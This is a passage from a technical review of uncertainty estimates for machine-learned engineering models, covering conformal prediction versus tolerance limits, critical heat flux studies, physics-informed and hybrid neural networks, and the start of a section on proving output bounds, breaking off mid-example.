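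The conformal bound is less cautious because its 95% is an average over the calibration sets the plant might have had. Each set gives a different bound with its own true coverage (the share of future bearings that outlast the bound). If errors are independent and have no ties, this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. The table gives the results for 59 errors.

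| Error used for the bound | Average coverage | Chance that true coverage is below 95% | Chance that it is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57th smallest (conformal) | 95.0% | 43% | 5.7% |
| 58th smallest | 96.7% | 20% | 1.5% |
| 59th smallest (tolerance limit) | 98.3% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The 43% comes from the same reasoning as Wilks's formula. The 57th smallest error is below Q if no more than two of the 59 errors are above Q. The chances of zero, one and two errors above Q are 4.8%, 15.1% and 23.0%, which add up to 42.9%.

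If many plants each calibrated their own conformal bound, 95% of all their bearings would outlast their bounds. But at 43% of the plants, more than 5% of bearings would fail before their bounds, and at about one plant in 17, more than 10% would. A company that owns all the plants might accept this, but a regulator approving one reactor with one calibration set needs the tolerance limit.

A larger calibration set makes the shortfall smaller but not less likely. With 1,000 errors, the conformal bound is the 951st smallest. Its true coverage is still below 95% almost half the time, but below 93% less than 1% of the time. A 95/95 tolerance limit is the 962nd smallest, so the two bounds are much closer than with 59 errors.

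The two methods therefore differ mainly in which error they pick. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) derived the probability that split conformal prediction has low coverage and showed that it also follows from the classical theory of tolerance limits. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) proved that ties between errors can only raise coverage above what the Beta distribution implies.

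### Changed conditions and dependent measurements

Neither guarantee holds if service conditions differ from those in the calibration set. For example, the look-up-table hybrid in the CTF code had much larger errors on rod bundles than on heated tubes, so a bound calibrated on tubes would fail too often in bundles. The optimiser's curse can also break these guarantees, even if the equipment stays the same, because the chosen design is not exchangeable with randomly selected calibration cases.

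Dependent measurements are harder to notice. Suppose the 59 errors come from only ten bearings, each measured about six times, and all the errors from one bearing are equal. The engineer then has ten independent results. The confidence of the tolerance limit falls from 95% to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The 57th smallest error now comes from the worst of the ten bearings, so the conformal bound covers a new bearing with a probability of 10/11, or 91%. The stated 95% is wrong for both methods, though the conformal figure falls less because its guarantee is weaker.

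Reactor reviewers also check whether errors from different experiments can be pooled, because pooling can hide conditions where the model is less accurate. Kaizer and colleagues advise separating the data at least by how the heating varies along the rod and, for pressurised-water reactors, by the type of channel. If the groups differ, engineers set the limit from the worst one. However, 14 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold will more likely than not show at least one difference where none exists.

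The traditional check for weak regions is to plot the errors against one input at a time and look for trends. This can miss a region where the model overpredicts only for a particular combination of pressure, flow and steam content. In recent reviews, NRC staff have examined three inputs together and found several such regions that required more analysis or testing.

### Coverage at a single operating point

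Full conditional coverage would mean 95% coverage at the exact pressure and flow where the reactor will run. Building on a result by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, Vovk proves that if the inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees this for every possible distribution must give an infinitely wide interval at least 95% of the time.

Suppose a method gives a finite interval at one operating point, and a second reactor behaves identically except in a tiny region around that point, where the true values are far outside the interval. If the region is small enough, the calibration data will almost certainly contain no measurement from it. The method then gives the same interval for both reactors, which is wrong for the second. Only an unbounded interval would contain the true values in every such case.

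Engineers can get around this result by assuming something about the system, such as a limit on how fast the quantity changes, or by accepting a weaker guarantee, such as correct coverage within each of a few groups. Group-wise conformal prediction, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, sorts the calibration cases into groups such as low and normal flow and calculates a separate bound for each. Every group needs at least 19 errors for a 95% conformal bound and 59 for a 95/95 tolerance limit. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a more general compromise, in which coverage has to be right on average after weighting cases by a chosen function of the inputs.

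Another approach varies the width of the interval from case to case. A second model predicts the size of the first model's error, and the score becomes the actual error divided by that prediction. The engineer finds the k-th smallest score as before and multiplies it by the predicted error for the new case. If the second model is poor, the intervals will be too wide for some cases and too narrow for others, but average coverage is still guaranteed.

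Wu and colleagues tried this on artificial data whose noise rose tenfold towards the middle of the range and then fell again. Constant-width intervals were too wide at the ends and too narrow in the middle. Scaling them with a neural network helped only in part of the range, because the network predicted the size of the errors poorly. With boosted decision trees for both models, the interval widths agreed well with the known correct widths.

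Nichols, Mascolino and Osborne (2026), in *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining*, scaled intervals for a surrogate model's predictions of how neutrons interact with reactor fuel. They trained one network to predict the surrogate's error and another to predict the random noise in the simulations. Their intervals were much narrower than group-wise intervals, and values that fell outside their intervals missed by much less.

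### Weighted and adaptive versions

Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, adjusts for a known change in how often different conditions occur. It weights each calibration error by how common its conditions are in service divided by how common they were in calibration. It weights the new case the same way and treats that case's unknown error as infinitely large. The bound is the smallest error that leaves no more than 5% of the total weight above it.

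Suppose 10 of 100 calibration errors come from low flow, but the plant will run at low flow half the time. Each low-flow error has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each normal-flow error has a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The 100 errors have a total weight of 100. A new low-flow case adds 5, which is 4.8% of the new total. That is nearly all of the allowed 5%, so the bound has to be the largest of the 100 errors. If low flow had made up only 9% of the calibration data, a new low-flow case would exceed the 5% and have no finite bound.

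This version needs an accurate estimate of the weights, and calibration data from every condition that will occur in service. It also assumes that errors under given conditions have the same distribution as in the calibration data. It can correct for low flow becoming more frequent, but not for a worn pump that changes how the coolant behaves at low flow. It also can't correct for tubes wider than any in the data, as in the blind benchmark.

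Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, makes no assumption about how conditions change. It adjusts the accepted chance of a miss after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(0.05 − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the last bound failed and 0 if it held, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α from 0.05 to 0.0025, so the next bound is much wider. After 19 successes, α returns to 0.05. If α falls to zero or below, the method gives an unlimited bound. The method guarantees that after 1,000 predictions, the share of misses is within 2 percentage points of 5%, however the system has changed.

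A smaller step makes the bounds steadier but slower to react. With γ = 0.005, the bound could fail 11 times in a row before becoming unlimited. The method also needs the true value soon after each prediction. Grid operators can supply it because they measure the power flow on a line within minutes. But bearings take years to fail, and reactor operators must never measure the critical heat flux by reaching it, so the adaptive version offers little for those uses.

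### Conformal and learned intervals for critical heat flux

Cazzola and colleagues compared conformal prediction with networks that learn their intervals during training. They removed three unreliable sources from the public critical heat flux data, along with all measurements in which the water entered at or above its boiling point. They used 80% of the remaining 22,872 points for training, 10% for choosing between models and 10% for testing. For conformal prediction, they set aside 300 of the training points for calibration.

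They tested two conformal versions, one with a constant width and one that scaled the width by a predicted error. (They call the second version adaptive, but it does not adjust to new outcomes as Gibbs and Candès's method does.) The other networks learned their intervals in three ways:

- One type predicted a mean and a standard deviation. A variant reused an already trained network and retrained only its last layer.
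- Another predicted the critical heat flux and separate lower and upper bounds. Its training penalised wide intervals and any coverage below 95%.
- A Bayesian network also predicted a standard deviation, and added the uncertainty in its own weights.

The table gives the results for a 95% target. The width is the average distance from the prediction to the edge of the interval, as a percentage of the prediction.

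| Method | Root-mean-square percentage error | Average width on each side | Coverage on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, constant width | 10.1% | 31.4% | 93.1% |
| Conformal, scaled width | 10.1% | 22.8% | 96.9% |
| Learned standard deviation | 10.8% | 20.8% | 97.2% |
| Learned standard deviation, last layer retrained | 10.3% | 39.6% | 99.2% |
| Learned lower and upper bounds | 10.1% | 19.2% below, 28.7% above | 96.0% |
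| Bayesian network | 11.1% | 17.5% | 95.6% |

Chance is a simpler explanation for the constant-width version's 93.1% coverage than the one Cazzola and colleagues give, which is that this version can't adapt to different conditions. Their explanation can't be the whole one, because the conformal guarantee of average coverage doesn't require the width to adapt. With 300 calibration points, true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, and the finite test set adds a little more variation, so neither 93.1% nor 96.9% is surprising. The team's own check supports this. When they repeated the calibration 10,000 times with 100 random points, the coverage followed the expected Beta distribution, which puts it below 95% in about 44% of trials.

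The Bayesian network had the narrowest intervals that reached the target, but the comparison favours the learned intervals. Among the networks with a learned standard deviation, Cazzola and colleagues discarded those that missed 95% coverage on the validation data and chose the Bayesian network from the rest. They did not select the conformal versions this way. Learned intervals also have no coverage guarantee of their own. Engineers could get one by using the learned standard deviation as the scale in conformal prediction, which would also narrow intervals that cover more than they need to.

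The constant-width intervals extended 302 kW/m² on either side of every prediction, which is 3% of a critical heat flux of 10,000 kW/m² but 60% of one of 500 kW/m². For all the methods with variable widths, the outlet quality, or steam fraction, was the only input clearly related to the relative width.

At an outlet quality below 0.25, where crowding bubbles usually cause the boiling crisis, the learned standard deviation gave interval widths of about 10 to 30%, and the Bayesian network gave 5 to 30%. Between 0.25 and 0.5, where the mechanism changes from crowding bubbles to dryout, the Bayesian network's widths reached 60%, and some scaled conformal intervals reached 160%. Above 0.5, where dryout dominates, the widths were mostly moderate but scattered. The models were not given the point where the mechanism changes, so the wider intervals around it are good evidence that they had learned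 some of the physics of boiling.

Wider intervals in the transition region may still not be wide enough. Cazzola and colleagues report widths for each region but coverage only for the data as a whole, so a shortfall in one region could go unnoticed. The variant with the retrained last layer shows signs of such a shortfall. Its interval width was nearly a fixed percentage of the prediction, and the few measurements outside its intervals were mostly at low critical heat flux. In one variant, the learned upper bound was below the prediction in 598 cases, or 2.6% of the data.

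Most of the Bayesian network's estimated uncertainty came from scatter in the data (8.6%), and little came from the model (2.2%). Cazzola and colleagues conclude that the scatter is intrinsic to boiling. But the data come from dozens of experiments over about 70 years, and an instrument error shared by one laboratory's measurements would also look like scatter. Because the team split the data so that each experiment contributed to the training, validation and test sets, the coverage figures apply to further measurements from the same experiments. To estimate coverage for a new test rig, engineers would have to hold out whole experiments and calibrate on the errors in those experiments.

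## Building physical knowledge into the model

Errors on held-out data show how accurate a model is only under conditions that someone has measured. Physical laws also hold outside those conditions. For example, energy is conserved even in a pipe that nobody has tested. Engineers therefore hope that a model containing the right physics will stay accurate in conditions its data don't cover.

Developers build physical knowledge into a model in three main ways. They can penalise a network during training for violating an equation, design the network so that it can't violate a physical law, or start from a physical formula and train a model to correct its errors.

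### A penalty for breaking an equation

A physics-informed neural network takes a position x and a time t and predicts a quantity û, such as the temperature in a metal bar. Heat spreads along the bar according to the equation ∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x², where α depends on the metal. Software can calculate the derivatives of û exactly from the network's own formula. The residual is the amount by which the prediction breaks the equation:

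r(x, t) = ∂û/∂t − α ∂²û/∂x²

Training then minimises a loss with four parts:

L = (w₁/N₁) Σ (û − y)² + (w₂/N₂) Σ r² + (w₃/N₃) Σ (û − g)² + (w₄/N₄) Σ (û − h)²

The first sum compares the network with measurements y. The second adds up the squared residual at chosen positions and times, known as collocation points. The third compares the network with the known temperatures g at the ends of the bar, and the fourth with the known starting temperatures h. The developer chooses the weights w₁ to w₄. Collocation points need no measurements, so the developer can place thousands of them where there are no sensors.

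The network can solve the equation without the first sum, but including it also lets training estimate an unknown coefficient, such as α, by adjusting it along with the network's weights. *Beyond Data-Driven*, a review by Labeb, Sallam and colleagues (2026), acknowledges that conventional solvers remain orders of magnitude faster and more accurate for simple linear problems. The case for these networks therefore rests on harder problems and on combining equations with sparse measurements.

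Critical heat flux has no complete theory, so there is no full equation to put in the loss. *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Vertical Tubes by Physics-informed Neural Networks* (Ahmed, Gatti and Zio, 2025) instead uses an empirical formula, the W-3 correlation from the reactor company Westinghouse. The loss penalizes one version of the network for departing from the formula's value and another for departing from its slopes.

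They conclude that the physics improved the predictions, but their results hardly support this. The root-mean-square percentage error was 16.6% for the plain network, 17.0% with the penalty on values and 16.4% with the penalty on slopes. Both penalised versions had slightly fewer predictions within 20% of the measured value than the plain network did. Differences this small could easily come from the random starting weights.

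The tuning points the same way. Ahmed and colleagues tried weights on the physics penalty from 0 to 1, and the best were 0.04 for values and 0.001 for slopes. To see how little 0.04 does, suppose the data at some point favour a value y and the formula gives p. The prediction that minimises (û − y)² + w(û − p)² is:

û = (y + wp) / (1 + w)

With w = 0.04, the formula moves the prediction less than 4% of the way from y to p. The network had nearly 20,000 training measurements, so it had little to learn from a formula less accurate than the data.

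### Laws that the network cannot break

A penalty only discourages violations. For some laws, the developer can instead choose an architecture that satisfies the law whatever its weights. For example, the networks of Ahmed and colleagues end with the softplus function, ln(1 + eᶻ), which is positive for every z, so the predicted critical heat flux can never be negative.

Conservation laws can work the same way. Suppose 100 kg of coolant per second reaches a junction and divides between two branches. A network with two separate outputs might predict 55 and 50, which creates 5 kg of water per second. The developer can instead have the network output a single number z and convert it into a share:

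s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The predicted flows are 100s and 100(1 − s), which always add up to 100.

A similar trick makes a model monotonic, meaning that its output never falls as an input rises. The function c + eᵃ·softplus(eᵇx + d) rises with x for any values of a, b, c and d, because eᵃ and eᵇ are positive. A sum of many such terms can follow a wide range of rising curves. Reversing the sign makes the output fall as x rises. This would prevent the sample network's predictions of critical heat flux from rising and falling as the tube gets wider, but it would be a mistake if the true value also rose with width somewhere.

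A network can obey conservation of mass exactly and still make large errors. If the coolant divides 40 to 60 between two branches and the network predicts 60 to 40, the prediction conserves mass but overestimates the flow in the first branch by 50%, so whatever that branch cools may overheat.

### A formula plus a learned correction

A hybrid model starts from a physical formula f(x). The developer calculates the formula's error for each training measurement yᵢ, eᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ), and then trains a model to predict the error from the inputs. The final prediction is the formula's value plus the predicted error.

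The 2025 study by Furlong and colleagues is an unusually direct test of what a formula contributes, because it compares models that differ only in whether they include one. It concerns dryout in heated tubes and uses two formulas, Biasi and Bowring, both empirical fits that reactor engineers have relied on for decades. Their mean errors on the study's data were 6.9% and 6.8%.

Furlong and colleagues combined each formula with each of three kinds of model: an ensemble of 20 networks, a Bayesian network and a deep Gaussian process, which stacks two layers of Gaussian processes. They also trained each kind of model without a formula. They trained all nine versions on the same 7,350 measurements, and then again on only nine measurements. The table gives mean errors on the same test set, and the average predicted standard deviation after training on nine measurements. The last column gives Furlong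 and colleagues' verdict on the models trained on nine measurements.

| Model | Error, 7,350 points | Error, 9 points | Stated standard deviation, 9 points | Verdict, 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, no formula | 1.9% | 35.4% | 23.5% | Underconfident |
| Ensemble with Biasi | 1.8% | 6.1% | 1.9% | Overconfident |
| Ensemble with Bowring | 1.9% | 6.4% | 2.7% | Overconfident |
| Bayesian network, no formula | 2.8% | 89.6% | 57.8% | Underconfident |
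| Bayesian network with Biasi | 2.8% | 9.6% | 12.1% | Underconfident |
| Bayesian network with Bowring | 2.9% | 6.5% | 15.5% | Underconfident |
| Deep Gaussian process, no formula | 6.3% | 62.9% | 9.8% | Overconfident |
| Deep Gaussian process with Biasi | 4.2% | 11.1% | 8.8% | Overconfident |
| Deep Gaussian process with Bowring | 5.2% | 10.3% | 7.4% | Overconfident |

With plentiful data, the formulas made almost no difference to the ensembles. The largest single error was slightly higher with the formulas (38% and 41%) than for the pure ensemble (36%).

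With nine points, the pure Bayesian network predicted roughly the same critical heat flux for every tube, while both hybrid ensembles were slightly more accurate than the formulas alone. The hybrids' largest errors were just under 60%, compared with 172% for the Biasi formula and 626% for the Bowring formula.

A learned correction can also make a good formula less accurate. The Bayesian network combined with the Biasi formula had an error of 9.6%, compared with 6.9% for the formula alone. Both deep Gaussian process hybrids were less accurate than the formulas they started from. Furlong and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a hybrid will be as accurate as its formula.

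The formulas did not make the stated uncertainty reliable. Adding the Biasi formula to the nine-point ensemble cut the error by a factor of about six but the stated standard deviation by a factor of twelve. That standard deviation measures only how much the members' predictions differ, so it leaves out any error in the shared formula that they all fail to correct. An engineer who trusted the stated 1.9% would use a 95% interval of about 3.8% on either side of the prediction, but the average error was larger than 3.8%.

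It is less certain that the pure ensemble is overconfident. If errors are normally distributed and the stated standard deviation is right, the mean error should be about 0.8 times the standard deviation. For the pure ensemble it was 1.5 times, which suggests overconfidence, but a few very large errors may have raised the mean, and the shape of the calibration curve is ambiguous. The hybrid with Biasi had a ratio of 3.2, so the conclusion that it is overconfident is well supported.

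The hybrids also relied on more data than the nine points. Their formulas summarise many earlier tube experiments, and Furlong and colleagues chose the network designs using a validation set of roughly 920 measurements, which they kept at full size. A team with only nine measurements in total would have no such validation set and no way to find out which hybrid predicted less accurately than its formula alone.

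The test points were a random sample from the ranges where both formulas are valid. The study therefore gives good evidence that a formula can replace missing data within its own range, but no evidence about conditions outside it.

### A small residual can hide a large error

Engineers who use a physics-informed network usually can't calculate its error, because they don't know the true solution. They can calculate the residual, but a small residual doesn't prove that the error is small.

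Fanaskov, Yu and colleagues (2024) give a simple counterexample in *Astral*. A bar runs from x = −1 to x = 1, with no heat source and both ends held at zero degrees. In the steady state, the temperature satisfies d²u/dx² = 0, so it is zero everywhere. A model could instead predict 100(1 − |x|), which rises in a straight line from zero at each end to 100 degrees in the middle. The second derivative of a straight line is zero, so the residual is zero everywhere except at the peak. Unless a collocation point sits exactly there, the loss is zero even though the prediction is 100 degrees too high in the middle. Physically, the kink is equivalent to a heat source at a single point. A network built from smooth functions can't form a perfect kink, but it can bend very sharply between two collocation points.

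Using more training points doesn't by itself prevent large errors between them. In *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026) construct, for every n, a function that has zero residual at n evenly spaced points and a large error almost everywhere between them. These functions get steeper as n grows, so limiting how steep the network can be rules them out once n is large enough. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, with this limit, the network converges to the true solution as the points fill the domain and the training loss goes to zero, provided that the equation has only one solution. This theorem doesn't bound the error after a finite amount of training, so they also derive explicit error bounds, which require a limit on the residual over the whole domain.

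Even a residual that is small everywhere can lead to a large error, because some systems amplify small disturbances. Suppose a chemical mixture heats itself, so that its temperature u above the surroundings grows according to du/dt = u, with time in hours. If the network's prediction breaks this equation by a constant 0.01 degrees per hour, its error after t hours is:

0.01 × (eᵗ − 1)

The error is 0.02 degrees after one hour and 220 degrees after ten. If the mixture instead cools itself according to du/dt = −u, the same residual never causes an error above 0.01 degrees. *Mathematical Modeling of Cancer-Bacterial Therapy* (2026) proves a similar bound for a model of tumour treatment, in which the error is at most a constant times the residuals and the constant grows exponentially with simulation length.

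These examples are extreme, so Fanaskov and colleagues also checked ordinary trained networks. On 100 heat-conduction problems with random material properties, the spatial correlation between the size of the residual and the size of the error averaged only 0.22. *Comparison of Trefftz-Based PINNs and Standard PINNs Focusing on Structure Preservation* (2026) shows a network that reduced its residual almost to zero and still predicted a clearly wrong temperature field. An ordinary network trained on correct values did not have this problem.

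Fanaskov and colleagues propose minimising an upper bound on the error instead of the residual. For heat conduction, the network predicts the heat flow as well as the temperature. The loss measures how far the predicted flow is from balancing the heat sources and from matching the flow implied by the predicted temperatures. A suitable combination of these two mismatches can't be smaller than the true error. The local version of this measure had a correlation of 0.82 with the error. The bound averaged 1.5 times the true error on one harder kind of equation and 1.7 times on another, which is tight enough to be useful.

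This bound covers an average of the error over the whole object, but safety usually depends on the hottest point. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues, 2026) calculates error intervals for individual points after transferring the network's prediction to a mesh like those used in conventional finite-element software. For linear problems, adding the calculated error to the prediction gives the finite-element solution exactly, so an engineer might instead run the conventional solver from the start.

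### Training failures and their fixes

Physics-informed networks fail on some easy equations. The standard example is ∂u/∂t + 50 ∂u/∂x = 0, which could describe warm and cool water carried quickly around a loop of pipe. If the starting pattern is sin x, the exact solution is sin(x − 50t), which is the same pattern moving along the pipe. A trained network often matches the starting pattern but then predicts zero almost everywhere.

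Training can settle on zero because zero satisfies the equation exactly. The network then violates the equation only during the short period when the starting pattern fades away. In a real loop, a slug of hot water would disappear from the prediction soon after the start.

Aditi Krishnapriyan and colleagues documented such failures in 2021 and blamed a loss function that is hard to minimise. Others blamed an imbalance between the terms of the loss, or training that fits the solution at late times before it is correct at early times. Researchers proposed a different fix for each cause.

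*FP64 is All You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes these training failures to rounding. Neural networks normally use single-precision numbers, which carry about seven significant digits. Near the failed solution, the loss changes so little from step to step that the optimiser stops prematurely. In single precision, networks trained from 2,000 different random starts all failed on the convection equation. When Xu and colleagues switched a failed network to double precision and continued training, the error fell steeply.

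Andersen and Matsubara (2026) found in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* that double precision isn't enough. On an equation for waves, double precision had worked with a grid of 101 × 101 collocation points but failed with 12 × 12. The residual of the failed networks dipped at the collocation points and was large between them. The networks had overfitted the points, much as the quartic curve overfitted the five motor readings.

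Their fix adds a penalty on the slope of the residual, so that the network can't make the residual small at one point and large beside it. This worked on the convection equation even in single precision. Combined with double precision, it reduced the relative error to about 0.0005% with 800 points, compared with 0.7% for double precision alone with 10,403 points. Overfitting doesn't explain every failure. On the Allen–Cahn equation, whose solutions have sharp boundaries, the residual was high both at the collocation points and elsewhere, and double precision fixed the problem.

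He and Yuan (2026), in *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone*, compared rival fixes under matched conditions, using an analysis plan they registered before expanding the study. On the convection equation, all five single-precision runs had errors between 80 and 101%. Double precision reduced four of these errors to between 4.5 and 8%, while the fifth stayed high, at 74%. Only one run met the study's criterion for success, an error below 5%, so the success count understates the improvement.

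They also tested a different architecture whose training rewards agreement between overlapping predictions. It succeeded in two of five runs in single precision and three of five in double, but one run that succeeded in single precision failed in double, with an error of 129%. He and Yuan did not test the penalty on the residual's slope, which has the best published results so far, though on only four benchmark equations.

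Engineers can catch many of these failures with little effort. Andersen and Matsubara calculate the residual at 10,000 random points not used in training, and treat a large gap between this and the residual at the training points as the sign of failure. Training from several random starts also helps, though agreement between runs is weak evidence of success, given the 2,000 failures in 2,000 runs. Neither check detects amplification or a mistake in the equation itself.

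### When the assumed physics is incomplete

Suppose a component sits 20 degrees above room temperature after a shutdown. An engineer assumes that it cools in proportion to its temperature u above the room, du/dt = −ku, and lets training estimate k. In fact the component still produces a little heat, and the true equation, with time in hours, is:

du/dt = −0.1u + 1

When the component is about 20 degrees above room temperature, it cools by 1 degree per hour, so training finds k = 0.05. The network then fits the early readings well and satisfies its equation, but it predicts that the component will cool all the way to room temperature. The real component stops cooling at 10 degrees above room temperature. The equation omits a heat source, and training compensates with a lower k, which works only near the temperatures in the data.

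A hybrid has the same weakness. If the fan in the motor example reaches its top speed at load setting 4, the formula 10 + 2x is right only up to that setting. A correction trained on accurate readings up to there is close to zero, so the hybrid predicts 22 degrees at setting 6 when the true value is 28. With a penalty, the prediction is a compromise between the data and the wrong formula. If the engineer measures 28 degrees at setting 6 and gives the formula the same weight as the data, the prediction is halfway between them, at 25. Repeating the measurement doesn't help, because the loss averages over the readings, so the formula keeps the same weight.

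Empirical formulas are especially prone to this. The W-3 formula covers tubes 5 to 18 mm wide, pressures from 6.9 to 15.9 MPa and flows from 1,356 to 6,781 kg/m²s. The 4 mm tube from the earlier heat-balance example, tested at 0.1 MPa and 143 kg/m²s, is outside all three ranges. The formula also describes the kind of boiling crisis in which bubbles crowd the surface, whereas the public database includes many cases of dryout. Under such conditions, a penalty for departing from W-3 would pull the model's predictions towards values there is no reason to trust.

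Vehicle engineers have a similar problem when they estimate the load on each wheel, which a car's safety systems need but can't easily measure. The usual physical model treats a quarter of the car as two masses joined by a spring and a damper. In *DBPnet*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) identify oversimplified physics and training that fails to converge when the sensors are noisy as persistent causes of inaccurate estimates. They modelled the suspension's geometry in detail and reported smaller average and maximum errors than other methods, both in simulations and on a real vehicle. Their network differs from the others in several ways, so the better physics may explain only part of the improvement.

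### Bayesian physics-informed networks

A Bayesian physics-informed network is meant to provide the missing uncertainty estimate. It differs from an ordinary Bayesian network in treating the equation as extra evidence. At each collocation point, it acts as if someone had measured the residual and found zero, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σᵣ. The posterior is then:

p(θ | data, physics) ∝ p(θ) × p(data | θ) × Π exp(−rᵢ² / 2σᵣ²)

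The product runs over the collocation points. A small σᵣ means the equation must hold almost exactly, while a larger one allows for imperfect physics.

This formula counts every collocation point as separate evidence, although all of them repeat the same equation. Ten thousand independent readings with a standard deviation of 3 degrees would determine an average to within 0.03 degrees. Ten thousand collocation points can narrow the posterior in a similar way, even if the equation is wrong. Developers can offset this by giving the physics a small weight, but then the stated uncertainty depends partly on a weight they chose by hand.

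Ramirez, Alcibar and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, applied the method to a power transformer at a floating solar plant in Spain. Paper soaked in oil insulates the transformer's windings, and heat gradually weakens the paper. An international standard gives the rate of ageing as:

V = 2^((T − 98)/6)

T is the winding temperature in °C. At 98 °C the insulation ages at the normal rate and has an expected life of 30 years. Every 6 °C above that doubles the rate. Predicting a winding temperature 6 °C too low therefore halves the estimated ageing rate, which is unsafe because the insulation will wear out sooner than expected.

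The team had four days of minute-by-minute readings (5,760 in all) of the load, the air temperature and the oil temperature at the top of the tank. The network predicted the oil temperature at every height and time from a one-dimensional heat equation. The air temperature set the value at the bottom of the tank, and the measured oil temperature set the value at the top. Training used 10,000 collocation points and gave the equation a weight of 0.0001. Two more formulas converted oil temperature into winding temperature and then into ageing.

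Ramirez and colleagues compared Bayesian networks with both Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary physics-informed network. Some versions predicted how the noise varied with height and time, while others assumed it was constant.

| Network | Root-mean-square error, degrees | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, varying noise | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| Bayesian, constant noise | 1.12 | 0.66 |
| Dropout, varying noise | 1.90 | 0.97 |
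| Dropout, constant noise | 1.96 | 1.10 |
| Ordinary physics-informed network | 2.55 | – |

The Bayesian networks were clearly more accurate than the others. The advantage of varying noise over constant noise is much less clear, because the errors changed by 0.21 and 0.47 degrees between repeated training runs.

The Bayesian network was poorly calibrated, with a miscalibration area of 0.20 with varying noise and 0.21 with constant noise. The difference is not meaningful because the area for the varying-noise version varied by 0.16, though Ramirez and colleagues describe that version as slightly better calibrated.

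The split between the two kinds of uncertainty also looks wrong. The epistemic variance ranged from 0.001 to 0.016, a standard deviation of at most 0.13 degrees, while the aleatoric variance ranged from 0.10 to 1.4. Yet the typical error was 1.09 degrees, and other networks trained on the same data had errors of up to 2.55 degrees. An error that depends this much on the choice of network can't be mostly random noise, so the aleatoric variance seems to include the Bayesian network's own errors.

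One experiment supports the aleatoric estimate. When the team added artificial noise of 2, 4 and 6% to the measurements, the aleatoric part rose each time and the epistemic part stayed about the same. The team did not run a matching test for the epistemic part, such as withholding a day of hot weather or removing a term from the equation to see whether the estimate rose.

Enforcing the physics at more collocation points did not always help. The CRPS was best with 10,000 points and tended to get worse with 20,000. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that too many points suppress the epistemic uncertainty and inflate the aleatoric part, which fits the concern about counting the same equation many times.

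For the most aged part of the insulation, the Bayesian network estimated 8.8 minutes of ageing over the four days, with a standard deviation of up to 1.5 minutes. The dropout network estimated 8.7 minutes, but its standard deviation of up to 13.1 minutes is too large for planning maintenance. Four days contain 5,760 minutes, so the insulation was ageing at about 0.15% of the normal rate. By the standard's formula, that corresponds to a steady winding temperature of about 42 °C. The study therefore didn't test the method at temperatures high enough to endanger the transformer.

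Ramirez and colleagues scored the ageing estimates against a conventional numerical solution of the same heat equation, so the scores measure how well the network solves the equation but not how well the equation describes the transformer. The conventional solution had been checked against fibre-optic sensors at several heights, which is reassuring for similar operating conditions. But the equation leaves out oil circulation, and the stated uncertainty covers only the oil temperature, treating the formulas for winding temperature and ageing as exact.

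### Does physics make extrapolation safe?

Building physics into a model makes it less likely to predict impossible states such as negative densities, which is why Labeb and colleagues call physics a "structural safeguard" for designs that have to work under new conditions. But dangerous predictions are usually physically possible. For example, a prediction that a motor will run 22 degrees above room temperature, or that a coolant flow will divide 60 to 40, can be wrong without violating any physical law.

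Physics makes extrapolation safe only if the equation stays true and complete under the new conditions. Conservation of energy will still hold, but the coefficients and empirical formulas that engineers combine with it may not, for example when a fan reaches its top speed or a boiling formula is used outside its range. Engineers are better able to judge whether a formula still applies than whether a neural network's weights do, because a formula comes with a stated range and a specialist can say what it leaves out. This is probably the best argument for using physics in a safety case.

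The model also has to obey the equation under those conditions. A built-in constraint ensures this everywhere, while a penalty applies only at collocation points. Developers can place these points in regions with no measurements, which is an advantage over ordinary training, but they still need to know the boundary and starting values there.

*Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023) found that, beyond the collocation points, the networks extrapolated almost as well as they interpolated for some equations and badly for others. Once a network fitted the training region perfectly, making it larger or adding points inside that region did not affect extrapolation. Training first on related equations cut the extrapolation error by up to 82%, though the remaining error may still be large if the original was very large.

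Satisfying the physical equation must be enough to determine the answer. It isn't enough if the law fixes only a total, if the network can violate the equation between collocation points (the points where training enforces it), or if the system amplifies small residuals. An engineer can test for amplification before training by checking whether a small disturbance in the real system grows or dies out.

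Even when a prediction is good, a safe decision needs a realistic estimate of the remaining error, and the evidence is weakest on whether these models can provide one. The hybrid ensembles of Furlong and colleagues were overconfident within the range of their formulas, and the transformer network was poorly calibrated on the plant that supplied its data. Neither study tested uncertainty estimates under new conditions.

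When the hybrid model in the CTF reactor code was tested under new conditions, in rod bundles, it still outperformed its look-up table, but its median error was about twice as large as on tubes.

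## Proving worst-case limits on a model's output

A physics penalty in training makes a network less likely to break a limit but doesn't rule it out. Neural network verification proves that a trained network's output stays within a bound for every input in a stated range.

Statistical bounds from held-out errors can't rule out rare violations. Even 5,000 violation-free tests on random patterns of electricity demand would only support a claim that violations occur in fewer than about 1 in 1,700 such patterns. A proof covers every pattern in the range, regardless of how often it occurs.

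### A network with two hidden neurons

Take a made-up network that predicts how much a change in a town's demand adds to the flow on a nearby power line. The change x is between −20 and 20 MW. The network has two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, and one output, y:

h₁ = max(0, x)

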